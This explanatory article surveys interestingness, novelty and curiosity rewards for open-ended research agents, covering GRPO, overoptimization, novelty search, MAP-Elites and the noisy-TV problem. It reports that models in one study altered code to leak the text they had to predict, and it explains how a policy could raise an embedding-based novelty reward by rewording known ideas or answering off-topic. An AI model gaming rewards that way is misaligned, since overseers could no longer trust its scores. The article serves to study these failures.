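# Judged interestingness as a training signal for open-ended research agents

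## What does it mean to reward a research agent for interestingness?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes research ideas and may also run experiments and write up the results. Some research agents work on a question that a person has set, but open-ended agents have no fixed final goal, so they must also choose what to work on next. One criterion for choosing is interestingness, which is how worthwhile an idea seems to a given judge. The judge may be a single researcher, a research community or another model. Developers turn the judge's verdicts into a score, which they use to pick ideas or to train the agent.

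Such a number is needed because research agents can produce results faster than people can evaluate them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model produced after receiving about 4,000 open problems. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Reviewing and absorbing the results takes far longer, even though the model didn't have to find the problems itself. The gap is wider in laboratory science, where ideas also have to be tested by experiment. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses. Experts selected three of its new suggestions of existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia and tested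 them in the laboratory. One inhibited several leukaemia cell lines, and the other two had limited effect.

DeBardeleben argues that an agent able to flood its readers with ideas may still be unable to sort them, because reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made. This argument works well for experiments but is weaker for mathematics, where the decisive check also runs on a computer. Even so, a proof checker cannot tell us whether a true theorem was worth proving. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that a machine could enumerate true statements, and that agents already produce conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them.

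The vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. The policy is the model whose outputs developers are trying to improve, here usually the one that proposes ideas. The reward is a number that a training or search procedure uses as its measure of how good an output was. A judge is a person or model that scores or compares ideas. Human judges are slow, and training can require many verdicts. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) sampled 64 answers per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so one pass through the pool would require about nine million scores. Developers therefore often train a reward model, which predicts a judge's verdicts and supplies rewards in the judge's place.

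Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual recipe: collect pairs of texts, record which one people preferred, and fine-tune a language model on those preferences until it can score any new text. The standard assumption about the labels, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) set out in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, is that text $i$ beats text $j$ with probability

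$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)/\beta}}$$

where $R$ is a hidden quality and $\beta$ measures how noisy the judges are. Equal quality gives a coin toss. The mathematics leaves open what $R$ stands for. If the judges happened to prefer confident prose, the reward model will have learned to measure confident prose.

### Novelty, surprise, importance and truth

Suppose a research agent has a hospital's records of knee replacements and proposes three hypotheses.

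A research agent might propose that patients with even record numbers recover as fast as patients with odd ones. Nobody has tested this, so the idea is novel, meaning that it differs by some stated measure from what people have already done or seen. It is also true, but it isn't worth investigating.

The agent proposes that having surgery on a Friday makes patients go home two days sooner. The records show this gap, which neither the surgeons nor the agent had expected. Surprise is the distance between what an observer expected and what it observed. Many people would also find the idea interesting, since it hints that the hospital does something right at weekends. Then somebody notices that the surgeons book their healthiest patients on Fridays. This explains the gap, so the interesting hypothesis is false.

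Finally, the agent proposes that patients who walk on the day of the operation leave sooner. If the surgeons have known this for years, the idea is dull and would score nothing for novelty or surprise. It is still the most important of the three, because it affects every patient's care. Research taste is the ability to make these judgments before anyone has looked at the records.

Ratings of qualities such as surprise and interest also diverge in practice. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) compared hypotheses from two searches, one for what a language model called interesting and one guided by shifts in the model's own beliefs. The two sets scored almost the same on human interest (0.74 and 0.73), but the first scored 0.15 on human surprise and the second 0.67. DeBardeleben cites experiments by O'Neill, Ghosal and colleagues in which fine-tuning made a model's hypotheses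 more feasible but less novel, as judged by a language model. Interestingness usually combines several of these qualities in unspecified proportions, so a rising score does not show which of them increased. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) define it as roughly "worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel" and argue that attempts at an exact formula have failed.

### Where the number comes from

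Developers have drawn on five main kinds of signal.

| Source of the signal | How it becomes a reward | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from past work | Measure how far an idea lies from earlier ideas or behaviour | Trivial variants can count as distant |
| The agent's own surprise | Compare the agent's beliefs before and after a result, as Agarwal and colleagues do | Pure noise can keep surprising the agent, and so can its own ignorance |
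| A foundation model's opinion | Ask a large general-purpose model what people would find interesting, as Zhang and colleagues do | The opinion may differ from what people actually value |
| Individual human ratings | Ask researchers to score or compare ideas | Ratings are slow, costly and personal |
| Community records | Use citations, peer-review scores or lists of notable results | Records arrive late and cover only work that somebody published |

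The agent's own surprise is an intrinsic reward, meaning that it is computed from the agent's experience instead of from success at an outside task. It needs no human opinion, which saves the expense of human raters but also means it can go wrong in ways a person would spot at once. The classic case is the noisy-TV problem, in which a surprise-seeking agent keeps attending to randomness forever.

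Human ratings are an imperfect standard for the other measures because they reflect the raters' own preferences. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), an audit of AI-generated research ideas, an idea's resemblance to a scientist's own ideas was the strongest single predictor of whether the scientist would adopt it. The scientists also discounted novelty. A reward model that fits such ratings well would learn both preferences.

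In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) favor community records mainly because such records average over many people. They object that individual ratings are expensive and that one person's preference is not a community's. They also note that open-ended ideas lack the checkable rewards, such as unit tests, that work for mathematics and code. They instead use citations, comparing only papers from the same field and year to remove the biases toward large fields and old papers. But a citation still records attention, which a paper can earn by being useful, fashionable or wrong in an instructive way. Gangloff's complaint that most current systems rely on a single proxy, and that each proxy has obvious counterexamples when used alone, applies to the whole table.

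### Where the reward acts

The same signal can do quite different jobs depending on where developers connect it.

A judgment of interestingness can be used to choose among finished ideas or to steer a search for better ones. In Co-Scientist's search, one component compares hypotheses in simulated debates and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. Other components rework the leading hypotheses and summarize what won and lost, and the system adds those summaries to the prompts for the next round. Gottweis and colleagues stress that this feedback loop involves no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which they list as future work. AutoDiscovery also runs a search, with a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset, and neither system changes the underlying model.

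The signal can also determine which tasks an agent practises. In OMNI, an agent learns skills in simulated worlds, including a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Each task starts with a sampling weight based on learning progress, the rate at which the agent's success on the task is changing. A foundation model receives a list of what the agent already does well and marks the remaining tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI then multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. In the Minecraft-like world, training rewards the agent with +1 for completing a task, not for the task's interestingness. The agent has little opportunity to make tasks look more interesting to the model, because it does not write them.

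The signal can also update the weights of the model that proposes the ideas. Tong and colleagues trained one model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers had more citations. They then used it as the reward model for a policy, Scientific Thinker, that reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up. Each judgment shifts the policy towards the kind of idea Scientific Judge picks, and these shifts accumulate over training.

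Many of the best-known systems, including Co-Scientist and OMNI, do not take this last step of updating a model's weights on the reward, so their results should not be read as evidence about rewarding interestingness in general. The clearest evidence that search and training can give different results comes from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same kind of reward for both. An automated system coded and ran each proposed improvement to a language-model training recipe, and the measured performance was the reward. When the reward guided search, the best recipe for teaching a small model mathematics reached 69.4% accuracy within ten rounds, against a baseline of 48.0%. When the reward was used to update weights on the same task, the average score of the proposals rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best proposal in each round showed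 no upward trend. On a companion task, two simple ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 near the end.

Si and colleagues' explanation is that a proposal whose code failed to run earned zero, so the policy did best on average by repeating simple ideas that nearly always ran. A search, by contrast, can keep its best result and ignore the failures. The comparison is imperfect because the searches used Claude and GPT-5 models, while the training updated the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. The reward was also based on test performance, not interestingness, though Si and colleagues suggest novelty and interestingness as rewards for later work. Still, nothing about a judged reward suggests that it would prevent a policy from repeating safe ideas.

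### How GRPO changes the weights

Both Si and colleagues and Tong and colleagues update their models with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares each output with its siblings. One round goes like this:

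1. The policy writes a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, for example $G$ follow-up ideas to one paper.
2. A reward model, or some other scorer, gives each output a reward $r_i$.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$.
4. The update makes outputs with positive advantage more likely and outputs with negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an output's probability beyond a set fraction in one round.
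5. A penalty limits drift from the starting model. Its size is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over the policy's own outputs of $\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model.

Ideas are hard to score directly because they have no natural scale. Tong and colleagues instead have Scientific Judge compare every pair of ideas in the group, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If four ideas win three, two, one and none of their comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

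Wins in a round robin always add up to the same total, so the mean reward is one half however good or bad the ideas are. Because the average reward therefore cannot show progress, Tong and colleagues measure it by comparing the trained model's ideas with the untrained model's. If a judge instead gives absolute scores and awards nearly every idea the same mark, the advantages shrink towards zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the group, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains for search tasks. When marks differ only slightly, dividing by the standard deviation scales the differences up to the usual size, including any that are just noise in the judging.

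Lambert explains that the drift penalty is largest when the policy puts substantial probability on text that was unlikely under the starting model. Some of that text is gibberish that happens to score well with the reward model, which the penalty is meant to prevent, but some may be the unusual ideas the agent is supposed to find.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. While Si and colleagues were developing one of their tasks, for instance, models several times altered the code so that it leaked the text they were supposed to predict. Overoptimization is a broader pattern in which, past some point, pushing an imperfect reward higher stops improving true quality or makes it worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this pattern by using a fixed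 "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training proxy reward models on its labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. Picking the best of several outputs, without training the policy, also led to overoptimization. The relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods, although they overoptimized at different rates. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

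How far the pushing can usefully go depends on how much the judges have said. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible outputs, $K$ the permitted drift, $M$ the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $p$ the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm is the discouraging part. Even if every output is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data ceiling by less than 40%. The proof assumes that quality follows a bell curve, but the predicted shape also fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model of 70 billion parameters. These experiments can locate the turning point because they have a gold score to check against. For interestingness nobody has one, and the training curve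 alone will not show where the turn comes.

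## What happens when novelty itself is the goal?

Novelty is the easiest part of interestingness to compute without a judge. A program that can measure distance can reward whatever is far from everything it has seen before. Researchers tried this on simulated robots long before they tried it on research ideas, and the robot experiments show why it can work and what it depends on.

### How novelty search works

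*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced novelty search, a change to evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copies the best candidate solutions in a population, with random changes. "Best" normally means closest to some objective. Lehman and Stanley objected that an objective can be deceptive, meaning that following it leads the search into a dead end. Their later example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls and loosens when the wearer pushes. A score for how far apart the fingers are would penalize pushing, the one move that works. They call such necessary intermediate moves stepping stones. Since nobody knows in advance which moves these are, they proposed rewarding anything new.

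Novelty search needs a description of behaviour, which is a list of numbers recording what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the coordinates of the place where it stopped. The route didn't count, and neither did the details of the neural network steering the robot, so a vast number of different networks share a single behaviour. The novelty score measures how empty the surroundings of a behaviour $x$ are:

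$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$, and the distance in the maze is the squared distance between two stopping places. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive, a permanent record of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. The archive discourages the population from returning to places it has already explored.

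Suppose $k=2$, the archive holds stopping places at (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (6,2), and the goal is at (2,3), just behind a wall. Robot A stops against the wall at (2,2), and robot B stops at (6,6). A's two nearest neighbours are (1,2) and (2,1), each at squared distance 1, so A scores 1. B's are (6,2), at squared distance 16, and A, at 32, so B scores 24. An objective that rewarded closeness to the goal would rank A higher, because A is 1 unit from the goal and B is 5.

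Novelty search breeds from B. If the program archives anything that scores above 6, it also archives B, and the next robot to stop beside B, at (6,5), scores only 5. The program then runs the new generation and scores it in the same way. At first a robot can earn a high score by crashing into a wall that no other robot has hit. Once the ways of crashing run out, only a robot that steers around walls can do anything new. The program also checks whether any robot has reached the goal, and stops when one has, but this check doesn't affect which robots breed.

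### The maze and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, ran the fullest tests. They used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds connections, and changed only the reward. One version rewarded progress towards the objective and another rewarded novelty, with $k=15$. The two maze tasks also had a control version that assigned scores at random. Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, and in the harder one the robot had to move much further from the goal before it could reach it. In the walking task, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to travel as far as it could, and its behaviour was described by the position of its centre of mass at each second.

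| Test | Objective rewarded | Novelty rewarded | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average attempts needed | 56,334 | 18,274 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two walls removed, runs solved | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |
| Walking, average distance over 50 runs | 2.88 m | 4.04 m | – |
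| Walking, best distance | 6.8 m | 13.7 m | – |

In the hard maze, selecting by the objective worked no better than selecting by random scores. Random selection removed the objective entirely and still almost never solved the maze, which rules out the explanation that any loosening of the objective would have helped.

The walking task shows how an objective can discard stepping stones. Early robots all fall over, so an objective based on distance favours the robot that falls furthest forward. Walking requires swinging the legs back and forth, but an early robot that does this still falls, and the objective discards it. Novelty search keeps it because it falls in a new way. About 80% of the novelty runs found a gait with a repeating rhythm, while over 40% of the objective runs settled on fewer than four steps.

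Abandoning the objective helped partly because the objective was misleading, and partly because the environment left few ways to behave differently. Walls and gravity rule out most behaviours, so a robot that keeps doing new things soon has to do something difficult. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls of the hard maze, so that robots could wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could end up somewhere new by leaving in a slightly different direction, without learning to navigate. Rewarding the objective did no better, solving it in 2 of 100 runs.

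The experiments also had a clear test of success, which an open-ended research agent lacks. The test played no part in breeding, but someone running novelty search on a maze can use it to pick out the one robot that reached the goal and ignore the thousands that stopped in corners.

### Different according to whom?

Describing a robot's behaviour by where it stopped worked well, partly because the goal of a maze is a place. Lehman and Stanley also tried other descriptions on the hard maze, and the amount of detail mattered less than whether the description could distinguish stepping stones from dead ends. Recording 200 positions along the route (400 numbers) did not significantly hurt performance. Dividing the maze into 16 squares, and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, made the search about three times slower but still far better than rewarding the objective.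 Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal did hurt performance. Robots on opposite sides of the goal then looked the same, and the search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.

Novelty search has worked less well on other tasks. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) cautions that an overly detailed description of behaviour can draw the search into regions irrelevant to the task. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) compared novelty search with random sampling for discovering the behaviours of a robot swarm. Novelty search gave minimal gains on average, and when a general image-recognition network supplied the description, random sampling always found more distinct behaviours. The paper suggests this is because novelty search brought in more uninteresting behaviours, about 5% more with hand-made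 descriptions and about 40% more with another kind of description.

*Agent Spaces* (2021) draws the general conclusion that what novelty search explores, and the diversity it achieves, depend on the beliefs of whoever chose the description. So novelty search does need somebody's opinion about which differences matter, but only at the start, and the program applies that opinion from then on.

Even a good description of behaviour doesn't solve every problem with novelty search. The abstract of *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* asserts that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random search over behaviours. This is useful because a program can pick a neural network at random but has no direct way to pick a behaviour at random. However, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that a system which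 seeks out whatever it has met least often eventually meets everything equally often, and that its learning then stagnates. They add that if there are more possible objects than the system could ever meet, the measure of novelty depends entirely on how somebody has grouped similar objects.

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) partly defend novelty search. They suggest that even after the population has reached the edges of the space, the search continues to favour candidates whose offspring behave in varied ways. If so, the population becomes more capable of producing variety, but the search still has no way to identify which varieties are worth having. Lehman and Stanley concede this about their own maze, where the search could go on forever producing robots that stop in slightly different places, which would not impress a human observer.

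### Adding a standard of quality

The smallest fix is a minimal criterion, a test that a candidate must pass before its novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley took the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce. In the maze with missing walls, for example, the criterion might require the robot to stop inside the maze. This would rule out the endless worthless stopping places outside without favoring any place inside. The criterion has to be easy to meet, though, because requiring robots to finish close to the goal would effectively bring back the deceptive objective. A minimal criterion also doesn't distinguish a candidate that barely passes from an excellent one.

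Quality-diversity methods do make that distinction. They look for the best example of each kind. Lehman and Stanley's own version let each candidate compete only with its neighbours, on the reasoning that nobody learns much by racing butterflies against bears. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, proposed a simpler method called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest, such as a robot's speed for the performance and its height and weight for the features. The program divides the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells, and places some random candidates in it. It then repeats these steps:

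1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant.
2. Measure the copy's features and performance.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the occupant. Otherwise throw it away.

Novelty alone gets a candidate into the grid only if its cell is empty. Otherwise the candidate has to be better than the one already there, so trivial variation alone isn't rewarded. The grid also keeps stepping stones, since a slow, heavy robot keeps its cell however fast the light ones become. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some of the best solutions and found long paths through many different regions of the grid.

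Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling. The test was a small problem in which a neural network had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The features were the network's total connection cost and its modularity. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites did significantly better than all three alternatives. It filled more of the grid, and it also found better single solutions than the evolutionary algorithm, which searched only for those. Mouret and Clune described these results as preliminary and planned to redo them. They could not explain why random sampling filled more cells than novelty search with local competition.

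In another of their examples, soft robots evolved in earlier work had rarely used a stiff material similar to bone, and the researchers wanted to see more of it. They could have added a reward for bone, but evolution might have overused it, and nobody knew how much to ask for. Making the amount of bone one axis of the grid avoids the problem, because the program then looks for the best robot at every level of bone. An agent's developers could treat unconventionality the same way, by asking for the best conventional idea and the best strange one without rewarding strangeness itself.

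It is difficult to find a performance measure for research that can take the place of robot speed. MAP-Elites needs a measure that the user trusts, and must apply it very often. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, calls the number of evaluations a drawback even in robotics. Evaluating one research proposal may take months in a laboratory. OMNI replaced the performance formula with a language model's judgment.

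### Paying a language model for unfamiliar ideas

An embedding model can give a research proposal coordinates by turning its text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content usually get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, used this to train a model directly on novelty. The work introduces SGI-Bench, a benchmark of scientific tasks, and adds an experiment in test-time reinforcement learning, which updates a model on the questions it has to answer, without any reference answers. For each question, the policy (Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model) writes eight proposals. An online search retrieves four related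 papers. If $\bar{c}$ is a proposal's average cosine similarity to those papers, its innovation score is

$$S = 10\,(1-\bar{c})$$

with values outside the range from 0 to 10 cut off. The novelty reward is 1 if $S$ is above 5 and 0 otherwise. A separate format reward gives another 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags. The total is the plain sum of the two, and GRPO uses it to update the model.

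A proposal with similarities of 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.43 to the four papers has an average of 0.52 and an innovation score of 4.8, so it gets no novelty reward. If the last similarity falls to 0.31, the average becomes 0.49, the score becomes 5.1, and the proposal gets the full reward. A score of 9 would get the same reward. A useful side effect of the threshold is that once all of a policy's proposals clear it, the novelty reward no longer favors stranger ones.

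The model learned the format within a few steps, and the novelty reward then climbed steadily. The average novelty score of its outputs rose from 49.36 to 62.06. In the published example, the model had to propose a new way to predict the three-dimensional structure of RNA. Before training, it suggested combining predicted contact maps with the energy functions of Rosetta, an established modelling program. After training, it proposed a "dual-branch transformer", a differentiable physics engine and a module for estimating uncertainty. The second answer is more specific, and the researchers present it as structural innovation, but it could equally be a list of fashionable components. Nobody built either system to test which predicts RNA structure better.

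The result shows that a model can learn to raise this score without labels, but it gives little evidence about whether the ideas improved. Feasibility was already the weak point of the models tested on SGI-Bench, where the best feasibility score was 22.90, compared with 51.36 for effectiveness. The researchers conclude that optimizing for novelty alone risks producing implausible ideas, and they recommend adding rewards for rigour and feasibility.

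Novelty search kept an archive of past results from the start, so a stopping place in the maze lost its value once robots had been there. The reward has no such archive of the model's own proposals, and its four neighbours are all published papers. A proposal that clears the threshold once will therefore clear it again if the search returns similar papers, and nothing in the reward discourages the model from suggesting a dual-branch transformer for every question.

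### Does distance between texts measure scientific novelty?

The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) says such scores rest on the assumption that truly novel ideas lie in sparse regions of the embedding space. But some fields are sparser than others, so an ordinary idea in a thinly studied field can look more novel than a radical one in a crowded field. A relative score, which compares an idea's isolation with that of its neighbours, reduces this bias, but a fixed threshold of 5 for every discipline does not.

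*Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) compared embedding-based scores with experts' ratings of novelty. Of the three standard embedding models tested, SPECTER2 did best, with a correlation of 0.333, and the others reached 0.287 and 0.157. SPECTER2's score therefore accounts for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. That might be enough signal to discard obvious duplicates, but a policy trained on the score would have many ways to raise it without producing ideas that experts consider more novel.

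The experts may account for some of the shortfall. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, show that the novelty scores given by reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, are confounded with paper quality. They therefore built a benchmark that needs no novelty ratings and ran ten systems on it. The systems could mostly detect surface redundancy, where a text repeats existing work in similar terms, but not conceptual redundancy, where it repeats the idea. Liu and Zhai recommend combining embeddings with language models. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) also supports combining measures. Scores based on a single kind of distance, including semantic distance, matched only a few of the novelty-related tags that other scientists had given the papers. A score that combined three kinds matched them better.

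The weakness at detecting conceptual redundancy suggests that an agent could easily raise an embedding-based reward by rewording a known idea. Suppose the hypothesis is that patients who walk on the day of a knee operation go home sooner, and the four retrieved papers all discuss early walking. A proposal about "same-day gravitational loading as a modulator of discharge kinetics" may have an embedding further from theirs, although a surgeon would immediately recognize the same idea. The opposite error is just as possible. The claim that early walking makes no difference would contradict all four papers and might be well worth testing, but it would probably score as a near-copy because it uses almost the same words.

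The model could earn a high reward even more easily by giving an irrelevant answer. If it answered the question about knee surgery with a well-formatted plan for calibrating telescopes, the plan would have low similarity to all four papers and could earn the maximum reward of 2. The RNA example stays on topic, so there is no sign that Qwen3-8B did this, but nothing in the reward prevents it.

Even when a proposal is honest and relevant, four papers are a small sample of the literature. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), the researchers judged the novelty of ideas from the most relevant papers a search could find. Those papers were often not enough, and the researchers sometimes relied on their wider knowledge of the field. A program that measures distances has no such knowledge, so if the search misses the paper that already contains the idea, the program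 counts the idea as new.

Developers can close some of these gaps. Requiring a minimum similarity to the question would serve as a minimal criterion and exclude the telescopes. *TIGER* (2026), which trains a model to propose ideas suited to a particular researcher, has another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring it, so that persuasive wording alone cannot raise the reward. This might also make the trick with unusual vocabulary less effective, though TIGER scores the rewritten ideas for the researcher's taste, not by embedding distance. TIGER also subtracts points for ideas that repackage existing work or would have little value even if they succeeded. A quality judge sets those penalties, so a reward that includes them again depends on a person's or model's judgment of what is worth doing.

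## Why can an agent rewarded for surprise get stuck on noise?

Novelty search compares a result with earlier results, while a reward for surprise compares it with a forecast, so the agent also needs a model that predicts what will happen next. Nobody has to decide which differences between results matter, because the agent goes wherever its predictions are poor. It can often learn something there, but not when the outcome is just noise.

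The psychologist Daniel Berlyne described curiosity in 1960 as a drive that novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity set off, as Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is also a co-author of that paper, turned curiosity into an intrinsic reward. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the reward as

$$r_t=\lVert \hat{s}_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert$$

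where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is what the model predicted the agent would observe after its action, and $s_{t+1}$ is what the agent did observe. Training makes the model better at predicting whatever the agent visits. Familiar places therefore stop earning reward, which should push the agent on to new ones.

### A coin and a pattern

Suppose an agent has two buttons. One tosses a fair coin and shows 1 for heads or 0 for tails. The other shows the next digit of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Before each press the model gives a forecast $p$ between 0 and 1, and the agent's reward is the squared error. For the coin, the average squared error is

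$$\tfrac12(1-p)^2+\tfrac12p^2=0.25+(p-0.5)^2$$

The best forecast for a coin toss is 0.5, which always leaves a squared error of 0.25. If the model also starts by forecasting 0.5 for the alternating digits, the agent gets 0.25 for them at first, but the error falls to zero once the model learns the pattern. From then on the agent gets 0.25 for each toss and nothing for the pattern, so it keeps tossing the coin. Learning more about the rest of the world makes this worse, because the other sources of reward disappear.

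Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data can reduce it and aleatoric if more data cannot. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, average surprise is the sum of a part that teaches the agent something and a part that doesn't:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(s_t\mid h_t)]=I(s_t;\theta\mid h_t)+H(s_t\mid h_t,\theta)$$

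Here $h_t$ is the agent's history and $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts that govern its environment. The first term on the right is the information the new observation carries about those facts. The second is the randomness that would remain for an observer who knew them all.

Each toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair gives one bit of surprise, all of it from randomness that the agent can't learn to predict. A trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails also gives one bit of surprise on its first toss, but all of it is information about the coin, and later tosses give no surprise. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore gets the same reward from either coin on the first toss, and after that it gets more from the fair coin, even though it learns nothing from it.

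In practice, whether something is noise also depends on the learner. A computer's pseudo-random number generator follows a short rule, but a small neural network may never find it. If it doesn't, an agent that relies on that network can get stuck watching the generator just as it can get stuck watching the coin.

### Curious agents in games and in a maze

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested prediction-error curiosity in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. In the games, the agents received no score and no signal that a game had ended, but they still beat random play in 75% of the Atari games with one way of encoding the screen and in 70% with another. In Super Mario Bros., an agent reached 11 levels.

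In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, a curious agent can score without trying to. A half-demolished wall is harder to predict than a complete one, so the agent kept hitting bricks. Losing brought back the complete wall, which the agent had seen many times, so it also learned to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suspect that game design partly explains this, since designers lay out games so that seeking new things tends to lead to progress. In games where it didn't, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

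The coin problem did not appear in the games, so the researchers built a nine-room maze to produce it. The agent earned +1 for reaching a goal far from its starting point. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, but agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

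The television drastically slowed learning, though with long enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. But these agents also received a reward for reaching the goal, which drew them away from the screen.

### What two filters remove

The encoding that scored 75% comes from a curiosity module that Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017. One network looks at the observations before and after an action and has to work out which action the agent took. To do this it needs features $\phi$ that capture what the agent's actions change, and it can ignore the rest. The module then measures surprise only in those features:

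$$r_t=\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

The features should exclude a television that runs by itself, because its picture gives no information about what the agent did. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that they can still include a television the agent controls with a remote. A sudden change of picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the screen helps identify the agent's action.

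Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested this with a simulated car whose position and speed define 100 regions to explore. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. An agent using curiosity based on Pathak's features covered 91% of the regions without the noise and 13% with it, the largest drop among the seven methods tested. These features can also leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect, which for an agent studying the weather would be most of its subject.

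Random network distillation, or RND, avoids forecasting the future at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed it later the same year. It works as follows:

1. Create a "target" neural network with random weights and never train it. It turns each observation $x$ into a meaningless but fixed list of numbers, $f(x)$.
2. Train a second network, $\hat{f}$, to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent meets.
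3. Reward the agent with the remaining error, $\lVert\hat{f}(x)-f(x)\rVert^2$.

The second network makes small errors on observations similar to those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that the observation is new. The coin soon earns little reward because there are only two pictures, heads and tails, and the second network can learn the right numbers for both, even though nobody can predict which will come next. Because the target is fixed and the second network can represent it, RND removes errors caused by random outcomes and by a model too simple for its task.

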